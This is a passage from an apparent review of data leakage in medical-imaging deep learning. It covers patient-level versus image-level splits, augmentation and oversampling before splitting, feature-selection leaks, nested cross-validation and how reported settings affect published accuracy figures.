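Tampu and colleagues trained a small network called LightOCT on three public OCT datasets, repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times for each split. Bussola and colleagues used a large network, ResNet-152, to turn each tile into a list of numbers and trained a simple classifier on the lists. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, used a three-dimensional network that reads the whole brain scan, which rules out leakage between slices. The scans came from 111 people, many of them scanned at several visits, and the image-level split could put scans of the same person from different visits in different sets. Calle, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing*, compared splits on OCT images of kidneys and on chest X-rays.

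| Study | Images and task | People | Patient-level split | Image-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampu | Breast OCT, cancer or healthy | 45 | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| Tampu | Retinal OCT (Srinivasan), 3 classes | 45 | 60.3% | 89.9% |
| Tampu | Retinal OCT (Kermany, version 2), 4 classes | 5,319 | 66.9% | 77.0% |
| Bussola | Heart tissue, failing or not | 209 | 91.5% | 97.8% |
| Bussola | Breast tumour, benign or malignant | 82 | 92.4% | 99.4% |
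| Bussola | Breast tumour, 8 subtypes | 82 | 64.4% | 94.0% |
| Bussola | Healthy tissue, 11 organs | 83 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Rumala | Repeat brain MRI, 3 classes | 111 | 67.1% | 97.3% |
| Calle | Kidney OCT, 3 tissue types | 10 kidneys | 84% | 100% |
| Calle | Chest X-ray, enlarged heart or not | 4,678 | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The Kermany dataset shows how a faulty split can spread. Its makers distributed it already divided into training and test images, and by early 2022 it had over 14,500 downloads from Kaggle. In version 2, Tampu and colleagues found that 92% of the test images came from patients who also had images in the training set. The LightOCT network scored 91.1% on that split but 66.9% on a proper one. On version 3, which has no patient overlap, it scored 70.4%. Two published studies trained models on version 2 and tested them on version 3, which could reintroduce the overlap, and reported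 scores of 99.6% and 99.8%.

Bussola and colleagues report inflation of "up to 41%", which matches a relative increase. On the eight tumour subtypes, cross-validated accuracy rose from 67.9% to 95.9%, which is 41% higher in relative terms but a gain of 28 percentage points. At least one later paper cites the figure as 41 percentage points.

Unlike the others, Rumala also tested the trained networks on scans from 26 more people. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 38.7% for the networks from the image-level split, and from 67.1% to 42.2% for those from the patient-level split. Guessing would give 33%. The difference between the two on the new people was not statistically significant, so the image-level split's 30-point advantage had disappeared. But the patient-level split's original 67.1% was also much too high. Rumala suggests that the networks had seen too few people to learn the disease well.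 The tests also included few people, so chance could account for some of the drop. Splitting by patient removes one source of error, but a small study can still be unreliable.

Repeat scans sometimes cause less inflation than this. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), by Wen and colleagues, cites an experiment by Bäckström and others in which splitting repeat scans by image rather than by patient added 8 points.

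### What determines the size of the effect

The most obvious factor in how much the choice of split matters is the number of images per patient. Calle and colleagues had 4,960 chest X-rays from 4,678 people, or 1.06 each, so few test images could come from a patient who was also in the training set, and splitting by image gave nearly the same result as splitting by patient. In their OCT data, by contrast, each kidney supplied 1,800 images.

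The kidney data also show that grouping by scan may not be enough. When Calle and colleagues kept each OCT scan's slices in one set but allowed scans of the same kidney in different sets, accuracy was still 97%. It dropped to 84% only when they kept all scans of each kidney in one set.

Splitting by slice instead of by patient inflates accuracy more when the dataset is small. When Yagis and colleagues cut OASIS from 200 people to 34, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 55.4% under the patient-level split, as expected with less training data, but rose from 96.7% to 99.2% under the slice-level split. A reader who saw only the slice-level results would conclude that 34 people were enough.

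When a task is easy, having the same patient's images in both the training and test sets can't inflate the score much. Bussola and colleagues' networks could tell 11 healthy organs apart almost perfectly whether or not the data were split by patient. Recognising the donor probably wouldn't have helped much there anyway, since one donor could supply slides of several organs.

The same reasoning may explain why having a patient's other eye in the training set inflates scores so little. Ullah and colleagues trained networks under both splits on ODIR-5K, a public collection with a photograph of each eye, and scored them on the same test eyes. They attribute only 1.2 points of AUC to the other eye's presence in the training set. The training set can contain at most one other eye from the same patient, and that eye may have a different diagnosis. On average across seven disease categories, 43.6%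 of the patients with a disease had it in only one eye.

Images of blood cells fall in between. *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images*, a 2026 paper, cites an experiment by Rajaraman and colleagues in which accuracy was 98.6% with a random split and 95.9% with a patient-level one. So it would be wrong to subtract 30 points from the results of every paper with an image-level split. A high figure doesn't prove there was a leak either, since Bussola and colleagues cite a network that reached 97.3% on breast tumours with a patient-level split.

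### How common the fault is

In a 2019 review, Wen and colleagues found that more than half of the Alzheimer's papers they surveyed may have had some leakage. Yagis and colleagues sorted 20 earlier brain-MRI papers and found clear leakage in nine, all of which had split their data by slice and reported accuracies between 90.5% and 99.9%. They suspected leakage in another nine. Five of these had probably split by slice, three had used the whole dataset to select features (a fault explained below), and one seemed to have done both.

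More recent reviews are not much more encouraging. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 44 studies, found only two that met all three of its criteria for credible results and names leakage as the main source of inflated figures. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray studies, could confirm a patient-level split in only four of 16 publications. Some of the other 12 may have split the data by patient without reporting it.

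Published results show the same pattern as the experiments. *More slices, less truth*, a 2022 study of MRI slices, notes that papers that test on randomly chosen images usually report over 95% accuracy, while those that test on separate patients report 60% to 90%. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a public set of leukaemia cell images. Entrants in the original competition had modest scores, and later papers that split by image reported nearly perfect ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments because the papers also differ in their methods.

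*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* (2022) describes a failed attempt to replicate a paper that had reported up to 99.99% accuracy on functional MRI. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers split the data by patient. When they split it by slice instead, median accuracy rose to 84%, still well below the original figure. Splitting by slice plausibly explains part of the original result, but this is unproven.

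Two audits from 2026 suggest that the problem has moved into newer kinds of research. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, 2026) examined models that answer written questions about pathology slides. Most of the training collections and tests for these models draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One widely used training collection included 92% of the patients in one test, 100% of those in another, and 83% of those in its own test set.

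Zhang, Kang and colleagues then ran one published model and found it 3 to 8 points more accurate on patients it had trained on than on the rest. The gap was in the same direction in all four subsets they examined, but the subsets overlap and contain few cases the model had not trained on (14 in the subset with the largest gap), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Duong and colleagues' audit is relevant to the disagreement in the previous section between Asare, who found that overlap inflated brain-tumour results, and Vangala and colleagues, who found that copies did not. In an earlier version of their paper, Duong and colleagues estimated the inflation at under half a point, an estimate they now call wrong. They had compared overlapping test images with clean ones, but the two groups came from different sources, so one may have been harder.

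The new estimate compares accuracy on the same images under two splits, one that kept only copies together and one that also kept each patient's images together. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower under the second split. For fully retrained networks, it fell by 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that, under the first split, had shared a patient but not a copy with the training set, and hardly changed on images that had shared neither. This supports the view that removing copies isn't enough if other images of the same patients remain.

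### How to split correctly

1. Make a table with one row per image that gives the patient, hospital, date and diagnosis.
2. Treat everything from one person as a single group: both eyes, all slices and tiles, and every visit.
3. Assign the groups to the training, tuning and test sets at random, keeping the share of each diagnosis similar.
4. Save the three lists of patients and have a program check that nobody is on two of them.
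5. Only then cut slides into tiles, normalise, select features or make altered copies for augmentation.

Bussola and colleagues have released software that carries out steps 2 and 3 automatically as part of preparing tiles.

A good description of the split takes only a few sentences. *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy*, a 2026 paper, reports that the team trained on 6,047 images from 230 patients at two hospitals, formed its cross-validation folds by patient, and tested the final model once on 1,800 images from 70 patients at a third hospital.

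By contrast, *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI*, also from 2026, calls its procedure leakage-free because the team split the data before augmenting it. This order only ensures that altered versions of the same slice stay in the same fold. The paper says the slices are organised by subject but relies on a "slice-level independence assumption", so a reader can't tell whether two slices of one brain could fall in different folds.

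Splitting the data by patient can still leave slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets. In one of the pathology collections that Zhang, Kang and colleagues audited, the two sets had no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides. Stain and scanner differ enough between hospitals that a simple classifier could identify the source of a slide with an AUC of at least 0.955. The team recommends preserved-site cross-validation, in which all slides from one hospital stay in the same fold. This works only if each hospital supplied slides from both diseased and healthy patients. If one hospital supplied all the diseased cases, no way of splitting the data will fix the problem.

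Calle and colleagues argue that the split should match the intended use. A patient-level split tests a model on new patients from the same hospitals, so a tool meant for other hospitals needs a split by hospital. When they kept each of their four X-ray collections whole instead of dividing it between training and testing, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.0%.

Yagis and colleagues warn that repeat scans can leak information from the future to the past, as when a network trains on a patient's 2020 scan and is tested on the same patient's 2017 scan. A team that wants to simulate future use can pick a cut-off date and test only on patients who first appear after it. Patients with scans from before and after that date belong in the training set.

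Some researchers defend splitting by visit. Rumala cites Little and colleagues, who argue that patient-level splits can make a network look worse than it is, because it has too few people to learn from. This is a fair concern with small datasets, but the remedy is to include more patients. Splitting by visit measures how well the network does on people already in its training data, which might suit a tool that monitors known patients, but not one that diagnoses new ones.

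### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation, mentioned earlier as a way for small studies to choose settings without using up their test data, puts one loop inside another. Calle and colleagues applied it to their ten kidneys, with nine combinations of settings to choose from:

1. Set one kidney aside for testing.
2. Take the first combination of settings. Train on eight of the other nine kidneys, score the network on the ninth, and repeat until each of the nine has had its turn. Average the nine scores.
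3. Do the same for the other eight combinations and keep the one with the best average.
4. Train a new network with those settings on all nine kidneys, and test it once on the kidney set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat everything with each of the other kidneys set aside, and average the ten test results.

With the first kidney set aside, the best settings averaged 93% in step 3, but the network scored only 73% on that kidney in step 4. Over all ten kidneys, test accuracy ranged from 71% to 96% and averaged 84%. A team that tested on only one kidney could have published any figure in that range without doing anything improper.

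The drawback of nested cross-validation is the amount of computing it needs. With *k* folds and *n* combinations of settings, the inner loop takes *k*(*k* − 1)*n* training runs, or 810 for the kidney images, plus ten for the final tests. Calle and colleagues needed 21.9 hours on one graphics processor for one combination of settings, and 1.6 hours on eight faster processors.

As with ordinary cross-validation, the average is taken over several networks, and the network a hospital would use, trained on all the data, is not itself tested. Calle and colleagues expect it to do somewhat better than the average because it learns from more data. Nested cross-validation protects against leakage only if both loops keep each patient's images together. Yagis and colleagues also used it when they split their data by slice, and still got 95% accuracy on randomly assigned diagnoses.

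### Leaks that survive a patient-level split

A team can split the data by patient and still leak information about the test set into training. The most serious example is selecting features before splitting. A feature is any measurement taken from the image, such as the thickness of one region of the brain. Some studies compute thousands of features and keep those that best separate diseased from healthy people.

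Suppose a study has 20 patients, ten of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no features that are pure noise. Each feature has about a 0.6% chance of matching the diagnosis in at least 16 of the 20 patients, so about 59 will do so by luck. If the team keeps those 59 and then splits the patients into training and test sets, the features will seem to work on the test patients too, because the team used those patients' diagnoses to choose them. Test accuracy might be 80% or more. If the team chose features using only the training patients, test accuracy would be near 50%.

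The three suspected cases of this kind in Yagis and colleagues' list reported accuracies of 86.0%, 91.9% and 100%, and two of the studies included fewer than 50 people. None used the image-analysis networks this report covers, but a deep-learning study has the same problem if it selects brain regions or slices by comparing diagnoses across the whole dataset.

Normalising on all the data is a milder fault. Researchers often subtract the dataset's average brightness from each image and divide by the dataset's spread. If they calculate both numbers from all the images, the test images slightly influence the training. Tampu and colleagues say the numbers should come from the training set alone, though they did not measure the effect. The effect is probably small in a large dataset, since the two numbers carry little information about any one patient and none about the diagnosis. Normalising each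 image by its own average and spread avoids the leak.

Choosing the model on the test set is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the data. It inflates results, as calculated earlier for 40 versions of a network. Wen and colleagues left this fault out of their 2019 count because most papers did not explain how the team chose its network. A few teams do disclose it. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) states that development versions of its model had already been evaluated on the main test set and four external ones, so readers can treat those results with more caution.

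### When a dataset has no patient identifiers

Repackaged datasets often lack patient identifiers, but a team can sometimes recover them. The file names are the first place to look. Tampu and colleagues found the overlap in the Kermany data because each file name contains a patient number.

The original source of a dataset may also still have the patient identifiers. Duong and colleagues downloaded the older collection that most of the Kaggle brain-tumour images come from, and shrank every image to a 64-by-64-pixel thumbnail. They compared each Kaggle image with each original in all eight rotations and reflections, and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.95. This gave them patient identifiers for 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images.

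If no source can be found, the team can group images that look nearly identical and keep each group in one set. If image A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in the same group, even if A and C look different. Long chains of matches need checking by eye, because a single false match can merge two unrelated patients. Grouping can also expose conflicting labels. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, found that 28 of the 1,224 images in a public dataset of mouth-tissue slides were exact duplicates filed under both "cancer" and "normal".

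Grouping images that look alike only partly substitutes for patient identifiers, because two images of one patient can look different. In Duong and colleagues' audit, 242 test images shared a patient with the training set even though the duplicate detector had found no link. To address this, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* repeats the analysis without the test cases that most resemble any training image. If the score does not drop, hidden overlap is less likely to explain it, though the remaining cases may also differ in difficulty.

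A team that has tried all this and still can't separate the patients should describe its split as image-level and limit its claims accordingly. The 2026 malaria paper, for example, says that its figures apply only to an image-level split and that clinical validation would need grouping by patient or slide.

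## Applying augmentation after the split

Researchers often add altered copies of training images to help a network learn, a practice called augmentation. This is sound if they split the data first and then alter only the training images. If they augment the whole dataset before splitting it at random, most test images will have a near-copy in the training set.

### Why researchers alter and copy images

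Rieck, Eisentraut and Buettner (2025), in *Broad-spectrum eye disease classification using a deep learning-based tailored software lens*, justify augmentation on the usual grounds that networks do better with more images, but images take a lot of work to collect and label. A photograph of a diseased retina still shows the disease after a program tilts it by ten degrees, so the tilted copy is another training example that nobody has to collect or label. It also helps train the network to ignore the angle of the camera.

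| Method | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Geometric changes | Rotates, flips, shifts, zooms or slants the image |
| Pixel changes | Alters brightness or contrast, or adds noise |
| Random oversampling | Repeats cases of a rare disease until the classes are closer in size |
| SMOTE | Invents a rare case whose measurements lie between those of a real one and a similar real one |
| MixUp | Blends two examples and their labels |
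| Synthetic images | Uses a second network, trained on real images, to generate new ones |

The last four methods can help when one diagnosis is rare. Without them, a network can score well in training while missing most cases of the rare disease.

Augmentation must not change an image's diagnosis. Pathologists can read a tissue slide at any angle, so *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (Ameen, Badary and colleagues, 2023) used flips and quarter turns. Flipping a chest X-ray left to right is riskier because it puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare condition.

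The benefit of augmentation varies between studies. Ameen and colleagues cite an experiment by Laves and others, who had 200 training images of the larynx and used augmentation to enlarge the set tenfold. The overlap between the networks' outlines and those drawn by humans rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. Jin and others had 262,144 training images of lymph nodes, and augmentation raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Hao and others found no consistent gain on prostate MRI.

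### How the wrong order leaks

Many teams augment on the fly. The software loads a small batch of training images, alters each one at random, trains the network on the results and discards them, so the network trains on slightly different versions in every epoch. The test images are never part of this process. *Sequential boundary tracking via reinforcement learning for overlapping cell resolution*, a 2026 study of sickle cell disease, describes this procedure. The team first split the data by microscope field, so all cells from one field stayed in the same set.

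Storing augmented copies is also safe if the split comes first. *MLHNet-Lung*, a 2026 study of lung CT images, divided 3,900 originals equally into training, tuning and test sets. It then made 3,900 altered copies from the 1,300 training images and left the other two sets unaltered.

Suppose instead that a team makes *k* versions of every image, counting the original, and then assigns each version to the training set with probability *p*. As with several images of one patient, a test image escapes overlap only if all *k* − 1 of its siblings (the other versions of the same original) stay out of the training set, each with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is therefore

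1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

The formula is very slightly off because a real split fixes the size of the training set. With four versions of each image and 80% of the images used for training, it gives 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

Augmented versions of the same image may be easier for a network to exploit than two different images of one patient. They nearly always have the same label, and augmentation trains the network to produce the same output for altered versions of an image.

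Keeping every version of a patient's images in the same set would prevent this leak even if augmentation came before the split, but splitting first is simpler. In cross-validation, the team has to repeat the augmentation in each round, using only that round's training folds. The same rule applies to MixUp and synthetic images: both examples that MixUp blends must come from the training set, as must every image used to train a generator.

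Augmenting images before splitting the data has been a known fault since at least 2019, when *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* called it a "late split". *RIDGE*, a checklist for studies that outline organs or lesions, includes an item against it.

### Altered copies in the test set

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, warns against a second fault, putting augmented copies of images in the test set. This can happen even if no other version of the same image is in the training set.

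If a test set has one image from each of 100 patients and the network gets 90 right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. If the team makes eight versions of each image and the network gets 720 of the 800 right, the same calculation gives about 2 points. Most of that extra precision is false, because there are still only 100 patients and a network that fails on a difficult image will probably fail on most of its altered versions too.

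Altered copies in the test set can also distort the score. The guide points out that a network may learn peculiarities of the altered images, and a test set full of such images can't reveal this. If the team augments only images of the rare disease, the test set also no longer reflects how common the disease is, which changes measures such as accuracy.

Ameen and colleagues recommend augmenting the test set after it has been separated. Networks they had trained without augmentation scored lower on altered test images than on the originals, while networks trained with augmentation scored about the same on both. Testing on altered images is a useful way to check whether a network can cope with a rotated slide. However, they count every altered copy as a separate trial when calculating confidence intervals, so the reduced uncertainty they list as a benefit is largely illusory. A team can still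 make this check by reporting the score on altered images next to the score on the originals.

### Oversampling before cross-validation

The most thorough measurement of the effect of augmenting before the split comes from radiomics, where software computes hundreds of hand-designed features of a tumour, such as its shape and texture, and a fairly simple classifier makes a prediction from them. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) used 15 public datasets of 51 to 922 cases each. The larger class was 1 to 4 times the size of the smaller one.

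Demircioğlu tested seven ways of balancing the classes, including random oversampling and SMOTE, and compared applying each one to only the training folds during five-fold cross-validation with applying it to the whole dataset beforehand. The bias is the difference in score between the best models from the two procedures, averaged over 30 repeats.

Balancing the whole dataset before splitting it raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The largest increases in sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy were between 0.31 and 0.37. The bias grew with the imbalance, because a more imbalanced dataset needs more added cases. Methods that balance the classes by discarding cases from the larger one raised the AUC by at most 0.042. These methods create no copies, but Demircioğlu still advises applying them only to the training data.

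Applying SMOTE before the split can leak test information into training even when the test set contains only real cases. Some of the synthetic cases lie between a training case and a test case, so the training set gains labelled examples very close to the test case. In one illustration with artificial data, this alone raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.87.

Demircioğlu also ran a simulation with random numbers and random labels, where no method can be expected to beat an AUC of 0.5 on new cases. Models scored about 0.5 when SMOTE was applied after the split but up to 0.90 when it was applied before, and having more cases made little difference. The whole gain came from leakage, as with the random diagnoses in the previous section.

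The simulation suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the AUC rises by about 0.10 for each step in the ratio between the classes, until it nears its maximum of 1. Demircioğlu applied this to a study in which Hinzpeter and others reported that radiomics could detect bone metastases invisible to radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. They had oversampled before splitting the data, and their larger class was about 2.3 times the size of the smaller. Demircioğlu estimates that the true AUC could be 0.65 to 0.70. This is a rough extrapolation, not a reanalysis of the data, but it is enough to put the claim in doubt.

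### What has been measured in deep networks

The radiomics figures can't be assumed to hold for deep networks that take images directly as input, and few studies have directly measured the effect of augmenting before the split in such networks. Tampu and colleagues, who measured the effect of splitting by image, named augmentation before the split as another source of leakage but did not test it.

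Ameen and colleagues compared 11 ways of augmenting images, varying which sets of images they altered and when. They used 11,759 photographs of tissue from 90 bladder slides, each showing either cancer or inflammation. They made eight versions of each photograph by flipping and rotating it, and trained four standard networks.

The highest test accuracy was 99.38% when the images were augmented before the test set was separated. It was 97.15% in the correct order, with the test sets augmented after the split. The error rate was therefore more than four times as high (2.85% against 0.62%).

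This experiment probably understates how much augmenting before the split can inflate scores. The task was easy, so the score had little room to rise. The team also split the data by photograph under every method, so photographs of the same slide could already be in both the training and test sets. An experiment that split by patient and changed only the timing of the augmentation would better isolate its effect.

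Ameen and colleagues also cite a study by Zeng and Zhang, who looked for breast cancer in small patches of tissue. Zeng and Zhang rotated 60,000 of the cancerous patches to triple their number, then split the pool at random. They had also set aside 30 patients, whose patches they did not alter.

| Measure | Test patches from the augmented pool | Patches from 30 separate patients |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 86.4% | 77.1% |
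| Balanced accuracy | 85.3% | 84.6% |

The F1 score depends on how common cancer is in the test set, and tripling only the cancerous patches made cancer more common. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common cancer is, hardly changed. So most of the 9-point drop in F1 probably reflects the changed mix of patches, not leakage. The two test sets also contain different patients, which further weakens the comparison.

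*Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, an August 2026 study that used text, facial behaviour and voice instead of scans, found a much larger effect. It compared a correct version of MixUp, which blended only training examples, with a faulty version in which one of the two blended examples could be a test participant. The faulty version raised the average F1 score by 27 to 33 percentage points. The two versions produced different numbers of blended examples, so some of the increase may have another cause.

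The effect therefore depends heavily on the task and the method, so no single correction would suit every paper. The 3 to 8 points that Duong and colleagues measured on brain tumours are for duplicates and shared patients, not augmented copies.

### The Faridpur eye photographs

A collection of eye photographs from two hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh, shows how hard it can be to work out what a team did. *Comparative analysis of CNN, Transformer, and Mamba-based models*, a study from October 2026, describes the public release, which contains 5,335 originals and 16,242 images that the makers produced by rotating, shifting, flipping and zooming them. Seventeen of the originals show pterygium, a growth on the front of the eye, and the other 5,318 show the retina.

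Four teams reported accuracies on these photographs in 2025 and 2026: Şevik and Mutlu (*Automated Multi-Class Classification of Retinal Pathologies*, 2025); Sabiri, Houmaidi and Abouaomar (*EYE-DEX*, 2025); Rieck and colleagues; and Cheng, Pan and colleagues (*Advanced retinal disease detection using RHT-Net*, 2026). In November 2026, Sourav, Miti and Mony compared these results and added their own in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*.

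| Study | Images | Order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieck and colleagues | 16,242, apparently the supplied copies | Split, then augmented further | 77.3% |
| Şevik and Mutlu | 1,841 originals chosen by an ophthalmologist | Split, then augmented | 86.1% |
| Sourav and colleagues | 4,370 originals left after an audit | Split, then augmented | 91.3% |
| Sabiri and colleagues | 5,335 originals and 16,242 supplied copies | Unclear | 92.4% |
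| Cheng and colleagues | 5,318 originals turned into 21,272 images | Augmented, then split | 96.1% |

Cheng and colleagues made four versions of each photograph (the original, one rotated by 45 degrees, one mirrored and one with added noise) and used 80% of the resulting images for training. This matches the worked example above, so only about 34 of their 4,254 test images would have had no other version of the same photograph in the training set. One passage of the paper implies that they split the photographs before making the versions, but then the number of test images would be a multiple of four, and 4,254 is not.

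Sabiri and colleagues write that they augmented only the training set. However, their test set has 1,624 images, a tenth of the 16,242 supplied copies. Their table of "original" images per disease also adds up to 21,577, the number of originals and copies combined. They credit their perfect score on pterygium to augmentation and the extra weight they gave to rare diseases. But the test set has nine pterygium images, and a tenth of the 17 originals would be only one or two. Most of the nine were therefore probably altered copies, with other versions of the same images in the training set.

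Rieck and colleagues correctly applied their own augmentation after the split, inside the training folds. But if they started from the supplied copies, as the count suggests, there was already leakage between the training and test folds. With about three copies per original and five folds, about 96% of their test images would have had another copy of the same original in the training set. They still reported the lowest accuracy of the five studies.

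The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of augmenting before or after the split. The teams used different photographs, networks and image sizes, and only some included pterygium. Rieck and colleagues, for example, shrank the images to 150 pixels across and retrained only the last layers of a standard network. Because of these differences, Sourav and colleagues decline to rank the results. Measuring the effect would require training the same network on the same set of photographs twice, once with augmentation before the split and once with it after.

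In their audit, Sourav and colleagues found that the 942 photographs with conflicting labels form 464 groups of identical images. In 167 of these groups, the same photograph is labeled both glaucoma and healthy. A network that gives identical photographs the same answer must get at least one wrong in each of the 464 groups, so its accuracy on all 5,318 photographs can't exceed 91.3%.

A random test set drawn from all these photographs should have roughly the same ceiling, yet Cheng and colleagues reported a higher figure, 96.1%, and did not describe removing any duplicates. Leaked siblings can't easily explain the difference, because the training set would contain siblings with both labels. The team may have removed duplicates without reporting it. Alternatively, the audit matched photographs after cropping as well as whole files, so some duplicates may differ at the edges, and the network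 may have used those differences.

Conflicting labels can also hide a leak. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined ordinary photographs that had a near-identical copy in the training set. Two standard networks classified about 96% of them correctly when the copy had the same label, but only 31% to 32% when it had a different one.

Sourav and colleagues removed the conflicting photographs, split the rest and only then augmented. They had to split by image because the release has no patient identifiers. They then tested their system for glaucoma on 720 healthy eyes and 80 with glaucoma from REFUGE, a collection of photographs taken elsewhere. A combination of three networks correctly identified only 24% of the healthy eyes. Adding a fourth network that specialised in the optic disc, where glaucoma damages the nerve, raised this specificity to 41%, which would still mean false alarms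 for 424 healthy eyes. Specificity on the Faridpur test set was 93%. Augmenting after the split removes one source of inflated results, but it doesn't ensure that a network will work on photographs from another hospital.

### How common the wrong order is

*Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* (Helal, Regala and Rahman, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera that takes tens of thousands of pictures of the gut. Four teams augmented their data before splitting or cross-validation, and two did not adequately describe how they divided the data. The share that augmented too early is therefore between 27% and 40%, depending on what those two did, although 15 studies on one task are too few to represent medical imaging as a whole.

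The most extreme of the four studies started with 226 images and used augmentation to increase the number about 21-fold before dividing them into five folds. On average, a test image would have had about 16 other versions of the same original in the training set. The study reported an accuracy of 98.2%.

Another of the four, by Caroppo and others, also tested its network on a second public dataset. Cross-validation accuracy within the two datasets was 95.7% and 98.2%, but accuracy was 93.4% when they trained on the first and tested on the second. Differences between the datasets could explain some or all of the drop.

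Demircioğlu searched for radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with unbalanced classes, and judged that five of 34 had probably resampled before splitting the data. Another paper was too vague to classify. Demircioğlu concludes that the fault is not widespread, but this seems to understate a problem that probably affected about one paper in seven.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a study applied augmentation after the split. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* reports that it was unclear whether one dataset's test set excluded augmented copies, and that the dataset's creators did not provide their code when asked. Other papers don't mention augmentation.

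### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation is legitimate. The network makes a prediction for each of several altered versions of a test image, and the software averages the predictions into one. Eight versions of one patient's scan therefore count as one test case, whereas padding the test set with them would count them as eight. No test data is used in training.

The gains from augmentation can be small. Ameen and colleagues cite work by Hoar and others, who outlined prostate cancer on MRI scans using 16 versions of each image. The Dice score rose from 54% to 56%, and its standard error stayed at 6%.

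A team has to declare test-time augmentation because it is part of the system being tested. A hospital that ran the same network only once per scan might get worse results, and running it 16 times takes more computing. The team should choose the alterations using the tuning set and treat every network it compares the same way. Sourav and colleagues state that they averaged flipped and rescaled views of each photograph, so readers know how the system produced its answers.

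## Recording augmentation, preprocessing and training settings

Readers cannot check a published result if the paper omits the settings, even when the team separated its patients correctly and augmented only the training images. The settings include the alterations used for augmentation, the preprocessing applied to every image (such as resizing) and the hyperparameters chosen during tuning.

If a paper doesn't report its augmentation, preprocessing and training settings, other teams can't repeat the work. Readers also can't tell what caused an improvement, which matters because many papers set out to show that a new network beats an old one.

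### When the gain comes from augmentation

Suppose a team designs a new network for detecting wrist fractures and measures the accuracy of four combinations on the same test patients.

| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 84% | 90% |
| New network | 85% | 91% |

If the paper compares only the new network with augmentation (91%) and the old one without it (84%), the new design appears to add 7 points. In the full table, the design adds 1 point and augmentation adds 6. The team may not have meant to mislead anyone, and may have copied the old network's score from an earlier paper that didn't mention augmentation either.

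In real results, the gain from a new design may depend on whether augmentation is used. If the new network scored 95% with augmentation, the new design would add 1 point without augmentation and 5 points with it. Readers would need the scores for both networks, with and without augmentation, to see this.

Kjelsrud, Løvstakken and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight image segmentation for echocardiography*, ran a similar comparison on ultrasound images of the heart. Their small network had 2 million parameters, and the large one had 33 million and came from nnU-Net, a program that configures a network and its training automatically for each dataset. At first the large network outlined the left ventricle better, with a Dice score of 0.93 against 0.90, but only the large one used augmentation. They then refined the small network in other ways and tested both networks with and without augmentation.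 The Hausdorff distance in the table is the largest gap between the network's outline and the human one, so lower is better.

| Network | Dice, without augmentation | Dice, with | Hausdorff distance, without | Hausdorff distance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, refined | 0.92 | 0.93 | 8.4 pixels | 7.8 pixels |
| Large (nnU-Net) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 10.0 pixels | 7.1 pixels |

The extra 31 million parameters made no visible difference to the Dice score. The two networks used different alterations, so this is not a perfect two-by-two comparison, but it shows that the first result alone would have been misleading.

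A paper needs to report the strength of its alterations as well as their names, because strength also affects the results. Kjelsrud and colleagues tried five versions of one recipe, which included shifting, scaling, rotating, adding noise and changing the brightness. Without augmentation, the small network's Dice score for the heart muscle was 0.84. It was 0.85 with the mildest version, which rotated images by up to 5 degrees, and 0.58 with the strongest, which rotated them by up to 30 degrees and widened the other ranges too. A list of the alterations without their ranges would not distinguish these two versions.

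Readers can't safely assume typical values for settings that a study doesn't report. Tupper and Gagné (2025), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images*, tested individual augmentations on 14 ultrasound tasks. The effect of each augmentation varied substantially between organs, and sometimes between similar tasks on the same images.

A gain credited to a new component can also come from another part of the network. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retested U-Mamba, a network that adds a newer type of layer, called Mamba, to an older design. They also tested the same network with the Mamba layers switched off, a comparison missing from the original publication. Averaged over six datasets, the Dice score was 86.8% for the original nnU-Net and 87.1% for both the better of two U-Mamba versions and the version with the Mamba layers off. The small gain came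 from a set of connections that let information skip layers.

Isensee and colleagues compared many recent networks in this way and found that most did not beat the original nnU-Net. Their group created nnU-Net, so they have an interest in the result. It had argued since *nnU-Net* (2018) that researchers severely underestimate the influence of everything except the network's design. But the U-Mamba comparison is hard to dismiss as favouritism, because both versions ran inside the same framework.

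### How often papers give the settings

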